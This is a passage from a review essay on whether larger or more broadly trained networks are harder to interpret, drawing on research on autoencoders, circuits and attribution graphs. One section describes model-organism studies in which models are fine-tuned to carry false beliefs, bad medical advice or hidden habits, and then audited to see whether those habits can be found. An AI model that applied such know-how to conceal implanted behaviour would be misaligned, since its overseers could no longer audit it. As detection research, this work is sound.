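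The researchers expected a simple rule but found a mechanism spread over several layers. A special marker precedes every sequence, and early layers build up a methionine signal there. One attention head in the last layer copies the signal into the blank, but only if heads in earlier layers have already marked the blank as the first position. With the supporting layers left in place, one of the two most important heads produced the right prediction in 50% of cases on its own and the other in 5%, while the two together produced it in every case.

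Other parts of the network compete with this signal. When the rest of a test protein was all alanine, the model predicted methionine for the blank until the chain reached about nine or ten residues, then switched to alanine. Jedryszek and Crook also found that the methionine circuit, when isolated, predicted methionine at 41% of positions inside proteins, where the full model never did. Other circuits evidently suppress it, but nobody has identified them.

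The finished explanation also showed that the model had learned to predict methionine by default at the first position. Its behaviour could easily be misread as evidence that it had learned when proteins keep that methionine. Cells often remove the first methionine later, so some database sequences start with a different amino acid, but the model still predicted methionine in most of 500 such sequences.

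Repeated segments in proteins are a second example. If the same stretch occurs twice, a model can fill in a blank in one copy by using the other. This method is easy to understand, but *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) found that in the protein model ESM-C, a circuit needed about a quarter of the model's components to reproduce 85% of this behaviour.

Neither task requires any knowledge that biologists lack, and the methionine model is tiny by current standards. A protein network can therefore be hard to explain without containing superhuman knowledge, though such knowledge could still add to the difficulty in larger models. Incomplete human knowledge clearly makes features harder to name. A person can recognise a dog's ear in a photograph without a database, but a feature for the Nudix box looks like scattered letters until someone supplies the label.

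## Do language models become harder to explain as they grow?

Like the ESM-2 protein models, language models often come in families trained on the same data, so breadth of training stays fixed while capability rises with size. The open Pythia family ranges from 14 million to 12 billion parameters.

Two other comparisons help separate size from capability. Researchers can compare checkpoints of the same model saved during training, such as the 154 available for each Pythia model, which differ in capability but not in size. They can also compare small and large models on a task easy enough that all of them do it equally well, which holds capability on that task fixed.

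A language model could become harder to explain as it grows because each feature is harder to interpret, because it has more features, or because explanations leave out more of its activity. There is good evidence that larger models have more features and some evidence that explanations of them leave out more, but the evidence doesn't show that individual features become harder to interpret.

### Explanation scores for single neurons

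An early result seemed to show that language models become harder to explain as they grow. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4 read passages where a neuron was very active and wrote a short explanation. It then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activity on each token of other passages. The score was usually the correlation between predicted and real activity, so a perfect explanation would score 1 and a useless one about 0.

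Most scores were low. Just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. Scores fell in later layers, and Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university course notes, that when the explained model gets larger, "the explanation scores plummet". OpenAI's summary of the paper, which has the same title, suggests that larger models may score lower because later layers are harder to explain. In that case, the cause would be depth rather than the total number of parameters.

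But the method may have failed on larger models for reasons other than unreadable features. In one layer of GPT-2 XL, single neurons scored 0.147 on average in a test that mixed strongly activating passages with random ones. Bills and colleagues also searched for directions that were easy to explain, and those averaged 0.718. The comparison is uneven because they tuned the directions to score well, but it suggests that the layer contained readable features that its neurons did not isolate. GPT-4 also wrote worse explanations than people did, and more capable explainers got higher scores. The decline with size therefore shows only that one 2023 method worked less well on single neurons in larger models.

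High scores can be misleading too. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied two stricter tests to GPT-4's explanations. The first checked whether a neuron responds to all the text that fits its explanation and to nothing else. The second checked whether changing the neuron's activity changes how the model uses the concept. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates on the first test and showed little or no causal effect on the second.

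### What random transformers do to size comparisons

A more basic problem with automated scores, including those for sparse autoencoder features, is that they can be about as high for a model that has learned nothing as for a trained one. Heap, Lawson, Farnik and Aitchison (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models of many sizes and on versions of the same models with random weights. In many settings, the features from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained ones.

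A random network still passes on information about which token it is reading, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active on the word "bank", and an explainer can describe that feature correctly. Simon and Zou's shuffled protein model likewise kept features for single amino acids but had none for biological concepts. A test for features that encode more than the identity of the input can therefore distinguish a trained network from a random one.

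The result makes it hard to compare sizes by their average scores. In an invented example, features score 0.80 in a small model and 0.75 in a large one, so the large model looks harder to read. If random copies of the two models score 0.75 and 0.60, training added 0.05 in the small model and 0.15 in the large one, which reverses the ranking. Each size therefore needs its own random baseline. Heap and colleagues studied autoencoder features, so their result doesn't directly overturn the 2023 decline for single neurons. But it does mean that average scores, whether they fall or stay steady across sizes, don't show what happened to the features the models learned.

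*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, a July 2026 paper on automated scoring, attributes most of the variation in such scores to choices in the pipeline that produces them. If two studies of different models report different scores, the difference could therefore come mostly from their methods.

Average interpretability scores can also hide problems with the features that matter most. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined hundreds of autoencoders with thousands of features each. In a typical autoencoder, the ten features that fired most often accounted for 7.8% of the total feature activity on an input, and in some they accounted for over 30%. The features that contributed most were less interpretable than the rest and more often near-duplicates. A simple average gives every feature equal weight, so a larger autoencoder could score better by adding thousands of rare,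 interpretable features even if the dominant ones remained hard to interpret.

### Neurons that recur across models

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) found that increasing a language model's size has opposite effects on different neurons. Instead of using explanation scores, they looked for neurons that appear in more than one model. They ran two separately trained models on the same 10 million tokens and correlated the activity of every neuron in one with that of every neuron in the other. They counted two neurons as a match if each was the other's most strongly correlated counterpart.

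They compared models from four families, with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. The number of matching neurons grew with the total number of neurons $N$ as

$$R = cN^{\alpha},$$

with $\alpha$ between about 0.5 and 0.7. If $\alpha$ is 0.68, a model with ten times as many neurons has 4.8 times as many matching ones, and their share of the total falls by about half.

To separate size from training, Dravid and colleagues then compared pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random starting point. The last column gives the share of neurons that matched at the end of training:

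| Parameters | Neurons | Matches after 52 billion tokens | Matches after 300 billion tokens | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3,072 | 513 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 31 million | 6,144 | 784 | 778 | 12.7% |
| 70 million | 12,288 | 1,394 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160 million | 36,864 | 3,186 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410 million | 98,304 | 5,154 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

Almost six times as much training hardly changed the number of matches, but larger models had far more at both checkpoints. Size therefore explains the trend better than training does, at least after the first 52 billion tokens. Counts were less stable earlier in training, when the largest of these models fell from 9,770 matches after 2 billion tokens to 3,787 after 21 billion. The same model had just 106 matches before training, so this measure, unlike the automated scores, clearly distinguishes trained networks from random ones.

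Matching neurons also became more selective as models grew. Dravid and colleagues measured this by comparing a neuron's output weights with the direction for every token in the vocabulary. A neuron that strongly promotes a few tokens scores high, while one that weakly affects many scores near zero. In Pythia, the average score for matching neurons rose with model size, but the average for other neurons stayed near zero.

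Dravid and colleagues found a similar split in image models by asking GPT-5.4 whether the pictures that most activated a neuron shared a visual feature. In larger models, more of the matching neurons passed this test and fewer of the others did. Both tests are only rough proxies for readability, as the researchers acknowledge.

A matching neuron can be very selective. Dravid and colleagues used the activity of one in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to pick JavaScript functions out of code in several languages, and it achieved an $F_1$ of 0.98. Another neuron in the model that was active on JavaScript, but had no match in the other model, scored 0.09. These are hand-picked examples, but larger Pythia models also had more matching neurons for code and mathematics generally, even though every size learned from the same mix of text.

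Dravid and colleagues explain the split with a simple model of how a network divides its limited capacity. They rank features by importance, with $w_r \propto r^{-\beta}$ for the feature in place $r$, and let $s_r$ measure how cleanly a single neuron isolates that feature. The network then solves

$$\max_{s_r\ge 0}\ \sum_r w_r\log(1+s_r)\quad\text{such that}\quad \sum_r s_r\le \kappa N ,$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant. The logarithm means that making an unclear feature a little cleaner is worth more than further improving one that is already clean. The solution is

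$$s_r=\max\!\Big(\big(r_0/r\big)^{\beta}-1,\ 0\Big),\qquad r_0\propto N^{1/\beta}\ \text{for large } N .$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 1.5 and the cutoff $r_0$ is 100. The tenth most important feature then has an isolation score of about 31, while the 200th has a score of 0 and shares neurons with many others. With ten times as many neurons, the cutoff rises to about 464, the tenth feature's score to about 315 and the 200th's to 2.5. Both features are now easier to read, but the network has ten times as many neurons and only 4.6 times as many features above the cutoff.

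Under the model's assumptions, a larger network also represents more features, so it never has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Elhage and colleagues' toy networks behaved similarly when their width was far below the number of useful features. Growth can therefore make the most important features clearer while most neurons still represent a mix of features. A researcher who picks out the clearest neurons will probably find larger networks easier to read, but one who samples neurons at random may not.

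### Larger dictionaries for larger models

If larger models represent more features, people have more to read even when each feature is clear. Gao and colleagues tested this by training autoencoders on models that shared GPT-4's design and training setup but differed in size. They allowed each autoencoder 32 active features per token. Larger models needed larger dictionaries of features to reach the same reconstruction error, and enlarging the dictionary reduced the error more slowly in larger models.

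Even in a single model, the returns diminish quickly. With 32 active features, Gao and colleagues' fitted formula for GPT-4 comes to about

$$\text{error}\approx 0.20+1.49\,n^{-0.163},$$

where $n$ is the number of features in the dictionary and an error of 1 is what one would get by always predicting the average activity. The formula gives an error of 0.42 for 131,000 features and 0.30 for 16 million. Halving the part of the error that depends on $n$ takes a dictionary about 70 times as large.

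The remaining 0.20 can't be a limit for infinitely large dictionaries, but it suggests that just adding features to a dictionary of practical size would leave part of the activity unexplained. Gao and colleagues suggest that this part may be noise or have a structure that a sparse list of features doesn't capture.

The comparison between models still doesn't isolate size. The larger models were also more capable, and their layers were presumably wider, so 32 active features had to describe a longer list of numbers. Pythia's checkpoints would allow a fairer comparison, because a large model should reach a small model's final loss partway through training. Researchers could compare that checkpoint with the finished small model, using dictionaries that are equally large relative to the width of each model's layers.

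Suitable tools already exist for other models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's set of autoencoders for every layer of its Gemma 2 models, as the first large open collection of this kind. A later release, Gemma Scope 2, covers the Gemma 3 family from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Having autoencoders for many sizes makes a comparison easier, but it doesn't show that the larger models are equally well explained. inneratom-ai found that the number of neurons needed per token rises about twentyfold with size in the Gemma 3 family.

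Nobody knows how many features a large model has. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, writes that the company found over 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but he estimates that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the 30 million would be at most 3% of Sonnet's total. A dictionary's size is also a poor measure of how many features a model has, because a larger dictionary often splits one broad feature into several narrow ones.

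*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that larger autoencoders recover more and finer features even when the language model stays the same. This progress shows that autoencoders are improving, but not whether the next, larger language model will be as easy to explain.

### The same task in models of different sizes

Having more parts would matter less if small and large models worked the same way. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) checked this on four simple tasks in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. In one, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". All but the weakest Pythia model ended training with about the same performance on each task, so on these tasks the models differed in size but hardly in capability or training data.

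In the 160-million-parameter model, some attention heads detect that "John" appears twice. Others use this to shift attention away from "John", and a third group copies "Mary" to the output or lowers the probability of "John". Tigges, Hanna and colleagues measured how much of the effect at each step came from the heads they had identified. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the output. Larger models therefore use broadly the same method, although other components could account for about half the effect at some steps.

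They then searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of a model's performance on each task. Larger models tended to have circuits with more components, and the correlation between model size and circuit size ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 across tasks. These correlations come from only a handful of models, and circuit sizes varied a lot during training. The larger circuits may also be no larger as a share of the model. Still, listing every component of a circuit would take more work in a larger model, even though a short description of the circuit's method would be much the same.

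Checkpoints saved during training show how a model changes while its size stays fixed. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped after 30 billion. When heads like this one stopped, others took over their roles, and the overall method stayed the same. A list of which heads do what can become outdated while the explanation of the method remains correct. More training did not make that method harder to describe, but the tasks were easy and the models had learned them early.

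Tasks that only large models can do are a tougher test. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) examined how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, answers multiple-choice questions. Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time on a broad exam, whereas versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters scored 25% and 26%, about the same as guessing. The study covered only how Chinchilla finds the letter that goes with the right answer, not how it determines which answer is right.

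Finding the main components was surprisingly easy. Of Chinchilla's about 5,200 attention heads and MLP layers (the layers between the attention layers), 45 supplied 80% of the total positive direct effect on the correct letter. When Lieberum and colleagues copied the activity of these 45 from one question into another, the model usually gave the letter correct for the first question. Some of the heads attend to the correct letter and copy it to the output.

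It was harder to explain how these heads recognise the correct letter. Lieberum and colleagues found that three dimensions of each head's activity were enough to reproduce its choice among A, B, C and D. They guessed that these dimensions represent an item's place in a list, such as "second". If so, the dimensions should work when the options have other labels. When the labels were random capital letters, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the effect. The heads seem to use both the position in the list and something specific to the familiar letters.

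Because the smaller models couldn't do the task, this study can't show whether size made the explanation harder. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the smaller models failed because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because the task is inherently difficult. The study does show that the tools for finding components can work in a model of this size, but an explanation based on ordinary questions can fail when the labels change.

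### How much attribution graphs leave out

Anthropic's researchers later tried to trace how features lead to one another in a commercial model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced a model's MLP layers with features from a cross-layer transcoder. These work like Lin and colleagues' sparse replacements for the layers of a chess network, except that features from several layers combine to imitate the output of layer $\ell$:

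$$\hat y^{\,\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'} .$$

Here $a^{\ell'}$ lists the feature scores at layer $\ell'$, and each matrix turns them into a contribution to layer $\ell$. The researchers use these scores and matrices to draw an attribution graph for one prompt. The graph shows how strongly each active feature affects later features and the output. "Error nodes" represent whatever the features do not reproduce.

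Ameisen and colleagues applied the method to a small 18-layer model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time. These are the results for the largest dictionary in each case:

| | Small 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the dictionary | 10 million | 30 million |
| Active features per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

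Haiku's error was almost twice as high, even though its dictionary had three times as many features and nearly three times as many were active at once. Larger dictionaries and more active features normally reduce the error, so the gap would probably have been wider with equal settings. This is the most direct evidence that explanations of larger models leave more out. But the comparison covers only two models, and Haiku is also more capable and was trained as a chat assistant, so the gap can't be attributed to size alone.

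A small reconstruction error can still have large effects. Ameisen and colleagues tested the small model on prompts where it predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. When they replaced all its MLP layers with features, its top prediction stayed the same only half the time. The errors build up from layer to layer, so the same error per layer could change the output more in a deeper model.

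Making a graph small enough to read also reduces its coverage. On one prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, where 1 would mean that error nodes had no influence. Cutting the graph to 55 nodes lowered the score to 0.70, and cutting it to 27 nodes lowered the score to 0.58. The graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given. If a model completes a second mention of "Aunt" with "Sally", the graph shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally" but not why the model attended to it.

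*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses these graphs to study Haiku in detail. When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku activates features for Texas, which then promote "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, Haiku output "Sacramento". They also found a shortcut that leads directly from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step explanation is right but incomplete.

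"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" roughly estimates that its attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Even those successes covered only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The paper gives no matching success rate for a smaller model, so the figure can't show whether Haiku is harder to explain because it is larger. The figure also depends on which prompts the researchers chose and what they found satisfying.

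Lindsey and colleagues found that more of Haiku's features represent the same concept across languages than a smaller model's do, and they link this to Haiku's greater capability. This may make a concept easier to explain in Haiku, because there may be one shared feature to understand where a less capable model has a separate one for each language.

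## Does narrowing the training or the data make a language model easier to explain?

The language models in those comparisons all learned from broad collections of text, so the comparisons can't show how much breadth adds to the difficulty. Researchers have reduced breadth in three ways: explaining a broad model on only one kind of text, training a small model on simple text, and fine-tuning a broad model (training it further) on one narrow task. Each makes something easier to explain, though not always the model itself.

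### Explaining a broad model on medical text only

A sparse autoencoder has a fixed number of features, and when it is trained on varied text, most of them represent common patterns. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, could list every London borough, but an autoencoder with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. The 2024 paper *Decoding Dark Matter* describes one way to find such rare concepts, by training a general autoencoder further on text from one subject, such as toxic language.

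O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained autoencoders from scratch on medical text alone. They used about 195,000 medical questions and answers, or roughly 50 million tokens, and recorded the activity of one layer in the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. They compared these autoencoders with general ones of the same capacity from Gemma Scope.

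Gemma's weights never changed, so neither did its size, capability or breadth of training. Any gain must therefore come from narrowing the text. This narrowing reduces the variety of what the explanation has to cover, rather than the variety of the network's training data.

On medical text, the medical autoencoders explained about 15–20% more of the variation in Gemma's activity than the general ones did with a similar number of active features. Gemma also predicted text better with their reconstructions inserted. To find out what each autoencoder had missed, O'Neill and colleagues looked for a matrix $B$ that predicts the error from the activity:

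$$x-\hat x\approx Bx .$$

If $B$ predicts the error well, the error contains directions that the autoencoder could have stored as features but didn't. The medical autoencoders left less of this error but, by the paper's measure, left a larger share of the variation unexplained by either the features or $B$. Narrowing the text recovered missing features, but it didn't remove the activity that a list of directions can't describe. This makes it hard to accept the paper's conclusion that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn every feature a subject requires.

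The medical features also scored higher overall on an automated readability test. These are some of the examples the researchers give, with the $F_1$ score for each feature's explanation:

| Medical autoencoder | $F_1$ | General autoencoder | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious mononucleosis | 1.00 | "Get" and its variations | 0.99 |
| Injuries to the femur | 1.00 | The word "often" | 0.98 |
| Taste sensations | 0.94 | "A" and "an" | 0.94 |

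Both full lists of examples average 0.95. The examples are hand-picked, so they can't show which autoencoder is more readable overall, but they do show that a feature can be clear and still have little to do with medicine. Much of the benefit of narrowing may be that the features concern what the researcher wants to know.

The comparison also favoured the medical autoencoders. O'Neill and colleagues scored the features on text from the medical collection they had used for training, and they had put every question in the same format, which probably made the activity easier to reconstruct. A general autoencoder might do better on contracts or computer code, but nobody tested the medical ones on either.

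Everything else that Gemma does remains unexplained. Even a medical answer could depend on behavior that medical exam questions rarely trigger, such as refusing a request. O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier work in which autoencoders trained on general text had no features for refusal, while those trained on chats did. Similarly, in Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, features that seemed separate on narrow data overlapped with others that the data never activated. Someone could train a dictionary for every subject, but nobody has shown that together they would be smaller or easier to read than one very large general dictionary.

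### Small models trained on children's stories

A more thorough approach is to narrow the model itself. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words a three- or four-year-old would understand. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters trained on these stories could write fluent ones, which much larger models trained on web text often failed to do.

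Eldan and Li also reported that such models were easier to interpret. They ran 20 stories through a model with 1 million parameters and looked at which words activated its neurons most. In one layer, the first neuron responded to pronouns that were the subject of a sentence and the second to actions. A neuron in another layer responded to adjectives. A fourth, which they chose because it had the highest activity, responded to the first mention of the main character. Neither of the two neurons they looked at in GPT-2 XL had an apparent role.

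They called this "preliminary evidence", and it can't show that breadth was the cause. GPT-2 XL has 1,500 times as many parameters and was trained on much more varied text, so the models differ in both size and breadth. They also differ in capability. When a child in a story asked whether cows can fly, the 1-million-parameter model wrote the mother's reply as "Yes, let's go!" The sample of neurons was also tiny. Bills and colleagues later found good explanations for very few of GPT-2 XL's neurons, so it is unsurprising that two of them were unclear.

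A further problem was that the researchers tested both models on children's stories. A neuron in GPT-2 XL that responds to legal citations would have nothing to respond to in these stories, so its strongest activations would be accidental. It would look meaningless even if its role were obvious on other text.

Later work that held size fixed suggests that TinyStories may be too narrow. Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) found that 59% of the TinyStories contain the phrase "once upon a time" (*Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*). They produced a more varied collection, also in simple language, by specifying a different theme, topic and style for each batch of stories. The most common four-word phrase in their collection appears in only 7% of stories.

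They then trained a one-layer model with 8 million parameters on each collection. The design of these models lets one calculate from the weights how strongly each token promotes every other token as the next one, if one ignores the attention layer. This gives a table of about 10 million numbers. In both models, many of the largest numbers join parts of a word, such as "decor" and "ations". But the TinyStories model also had large numbers for many stock phrases, and its largest linked the start of a story to "once". Between 6% and 10% of its unusually large numbers involved stray characters from errors in the data.

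Finke and colleagues describe the model with more varied training as more interpretable. That fits the diversity hypothesis, since both collections are narrow but one has more variety within its subject. But they didn't measure whether people found either model easier to explain, and they acknowledge that there is no good substitute for researchers' own judgement of this. A stock phrase in the weights is also quite easy to read, though it only shows that the model has memorised the phrase instead of learning something more general about language.

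Small story models are also a limited guide to large ones because they contain less to explain. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports readable circuits in five-layer models trained on TinyStories, with neurons for grammar, characters' states and simple storytelling conventions. It notes that models of this scale are incapable of abstract reasoning and lack world knowledge. The circuits are readable partly because of an unusual network design, so the result does not isolate the effect of narrow data.

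### What narrow fine-tuning leaves behind

Fine-tuning keeps the network's size and design fixed and narrows only the last stage of its training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts about a subject such as cake baking. Others had learned to give bad medical advice, to hint at a secret word or to express a love of cats.

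The researchers compared each model with the version from before fine-tuning. They ran both on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and averaged the difference between their activity at each of the first five tokens:

$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h^{\text{tuned}}_{i,j}-h^{\text{original}}_{i,j}\big).$$

Here $h_{i,j}$ is the activity of a middle layer at token $j$ of text $i$, and $N$ is 10,000. The texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, but the average difference revealed what the model had been fine-tuned on. When the researchers translated the difference for one cake-baking model into words, the top results included "Culinary". When they added the cat-loving model's difference to that model's activity and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about "cozy cat coffee".

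They gave these results to an AI agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had been fine-tuned to do. With five questions to the models, it identified the general purpose of 91% of them. An agent that could only chat with the models identified the purpose of 39%, even with 50 questions. The first agent did less well on finer details, scoring at least 4 out of 5 for only 30% of the models.

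Minder and colleagues suspected that the traces come from overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing "cakes" all the time, whatever the input. To test this, they removed the effect of fine-tuning along the direction $\bar\delta$ only:

$$\tilde h=h^{\text{tuned}}-\frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{T}}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}\big(h^{\text{tuned}}-h^{\text{original}}\big).$$

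Suppose a layer has two units and $\bar\delta$ involves only the first. If the activity is (1, 1) in the original model and (5, 2) in the fine-tuned one, the formula gives (1, 2), which undoes the change in the first unit and keeps the change in the second. Applying the formula made predictions on the fine-tuning data worse in all three models tested. In two of them, it made predictions on ordinary text better, as expected if the direction represents overfitting. The result for the third was unclear, because changing its activity in almost any direction made its predictions somewhat worse.

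If narrow data caused the traces, broader data should weaken them. The researchers kept 40,000 documents containing false facts and mixed in up to twice as many pieces of general web text. Even one piece for every ten documents greatly reduced the traces. With equal amounts, the agent could identify little more than the topic. With twice as much general text, adding the difference to a model's activity had almost no visible effect on what the model wrote about. The models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B, so the traces may have weakened partly because there was less to find. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

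This is some of the clearest evidence that narrow training makes the change to a model easier to read, but not the model itself. Subtracting one model's activity from the other's removes what they have in common, which includes nearly everything learned before fine-tuning. A researcher who finds "Culinary" in the difference learns what the fine-tuning was about, but not how the model forms a sentence or recalls a capital city.

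The effect of mixing also depends on the method used to detect the traces. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the two models' outputs instead of their internal activity, and it found more words related to the fine-tuning at every ratio up to two parts general text to one part narrow. Some of the information that seemed to disappear was still present in the outputs. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that mixing in chat data only partly removed the traces, and did not weaken them in one type of cake-baking model.

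In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested more carefully whether the way a model learns a habit affects how easily people can find it. They trained 61 models with about 1 billion parameters, each with one of three habits: believing false facts about cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines whenever the military came up. They adjusted the training so that nearly all the models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Differences in the habit's strength therefore can't explain most of the differences in how easily people could find it.

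Those differences were large and depended on the training method, the habit, the model's design and how the researchers had produced the data. Few patterns held across all the tests. The most consistent one was that a habit was often harder to find when the researchers had built it into the model's ordinary, broad post-training instead of adding it afterwards. That supports the link between narrow training and readable traces. But the habit was generally much harder still to find in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers, so the variety of the data is only one of several factors.

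### Can a specialist do without broad training?

Fine-tuning leaves all the earlier knowledge in place. To get a model that is narrow throughout, a developer can train one from scratch on a single subject or remove whatever a broad model doesn't need for that subject. Michaud and colleagues tried both, but they measured how well the resulting networks performed, not how easy they were to explain.

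In their task with 64 bits, the skill that required broad training combines four simpler skills. Networks with two hidden layers learned the combined skill faster and more reliably than networks with one, perhaps because the first layer can handle the simpler skills and the second can combine them. But 19 of 40 networks with a single hidden layer also learned it from the broad data, so this can't be the whole explanation.

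If useful skills build on one another in the same way, a model trained only on medical text might never become a good medical model. Narrow training can be enough when the skills don't build on one another like this.

The other option is to prune a broad network, which means removing the neurons that matter least to the chosen skill. Plain pruning didn't reliably separate unrelated skills, because they often shared neurons. Michaud and colleagues got better results by first training the network further on the skill they wanted, with an added penalty:

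$$R(\theta)=\sum_{g}\sqrt{\sum_{i\in g}\theta_i^2}\,.$$

Each group $g$ contains all the weights into and out of one neuron. Suppose two neurons each have squared weights that add up to 25. The penalty is $\sqrt{25} + \sqrt{25} = 10$. If one neuron had all the squared weight instead, the penalty would be $\sqrt{50}$, or about 7.1. The network can therefore lower the penalty by concentrating a skill in a few neurons and shrinking the weights of the rest to almost nothing. After this training, the researchers could remove more neurons without losing the skill they wanted, and a little retraining no longer brought back the unwanted skill.

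Pruning also worked well on handwritten digits. The researchers wanted a small network that could recognise even digits with 97% accuracy. They could consistently achieve this with fewer than 25 hidden neurons only by pruning a larger network trained on all ten digits. Broad training followed by pruning can therefore produce a smaller specialised network, which should at least leave fewer parts to search.

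The results for language models are less encouraging. To make a Python specialist, the researchers pruned Llama 3.2 1B and retrained it on Python code. For a given size and amount of data, this worked better than training a new model from scratch or training one to imitate a larger model. But after moderate retraining, removing parts at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed least important for Python. Evidently, the skill wasn't confined to a set of neurons that the method could find. The researchers also didn't test what the pruned model still knew about other subjects, so it may not have become much narrower.

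Whether pruning can produce a simple specialist may depend on how broad models work. If a model's abilities come from many separate circuits, developers could keep only the few that a task needs, leaving less to explain. If they come mostly from one general method that every task uses, a good specialist would have to keep that method, which might be the hardest part to explain.

### The whole network or only the part under study?

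So far, the evidence suggests that narrowing the training or the data can make some aspects of a language model easier to explain. The medical autoencoders explained Gemma's activity on medical text better, and the changes made by fine-tuning were easy to detect. Neither result suggests that the rest of the network became easier to understand. The TinyStories models are narrow throughout, but they are also tiny, and the models trained on more varied stories did better in the one comparison that kept size fixed. Narrow training also did not guarantee readable neurons in Leela or a single explanation of the logic-gate networks.

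A fair test would compare two language models with the same design and number of parameters, one trained only on stories and the other on the same stories plus general web text. Researchers would pick versions that predict stories equally well and try to explain how each does it. If the broad model's story predictions were harder to explain, its other knowledge would be making them so. If both models were equally hard to explain on stories, breadth would mainly add more things to explain.

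Explaining one part of a model is enough for some purposes. A hospital that uses a model only to answer medical questions has little reason to care how the model writes poetry. But the hospital would still need to know that nothing outside the medical dictionary affects the answers, and a dictionary made from medical text alone can't establish that.

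## Can network design or a stronger explainer offset the difficulty?

Networks of the same size can be easier or harder to understand depending on their design or training. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, was easier for people to read than the similarly sized DINOv2. Difficulty also depends on the reader, since a capable AI model might easily recognize a concept that baffles a person. If either effect is large, breadth, capability and size explain less of the difficulty than they seem to.

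### Transformers with most weights set to zero

In an ordinary, "dense" transformer, nearly all the weights are nonzero, so tracing a computation means following thousands of connections from each neuron. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers that can use only a few of these connections (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They reduced the share they kept over the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

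All the models learned from Python code. The researchers tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a piece of text in the code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it alone. The parts of a circuit, called nodes, are single neurons and the channels through which layers exchange information. The search gives each node $i$ a switch $m_i$, which is 1 if the node stays and 0 if it goes:

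$$x_i \;\to\; m_i x_i + (1-m_i)\,\bar x_i ,\qquad \min_m\Big(\text{task loss}+\lambda\sum_i m_i\Big).$$

Each removed node is frozen at its average activity $\bar x_i$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each node kept. The researchers usually looked for circuits with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. They then counted the edges in each circuit (the nonzero weights that connect its nodes) and took the geometric mean of the counts over the tasks, so two circuits with 10 and 1,000 edges would average 100.

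The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with a similar loss on Python code. The two models were therefore about equal in capability and breadth, but not in number of parameters. Making a model's weights sparser without adding parameters makes it worse, so a sparse model needs more parameters, most of them zero, to match a dense one.

Part of the gain also comes from measuring circuit size in edges rather than nodes. If ten nodes feed into another ten, the circuit has 20 nodes in either model, but about 100 edges in a dense model and perhaps 20 in a sparse one. Fewer edges still mean less to trace. The search may also return circuits larger than the smallest one, and if it overshoots by a larger factor in dense models, the true ratio is below 16.

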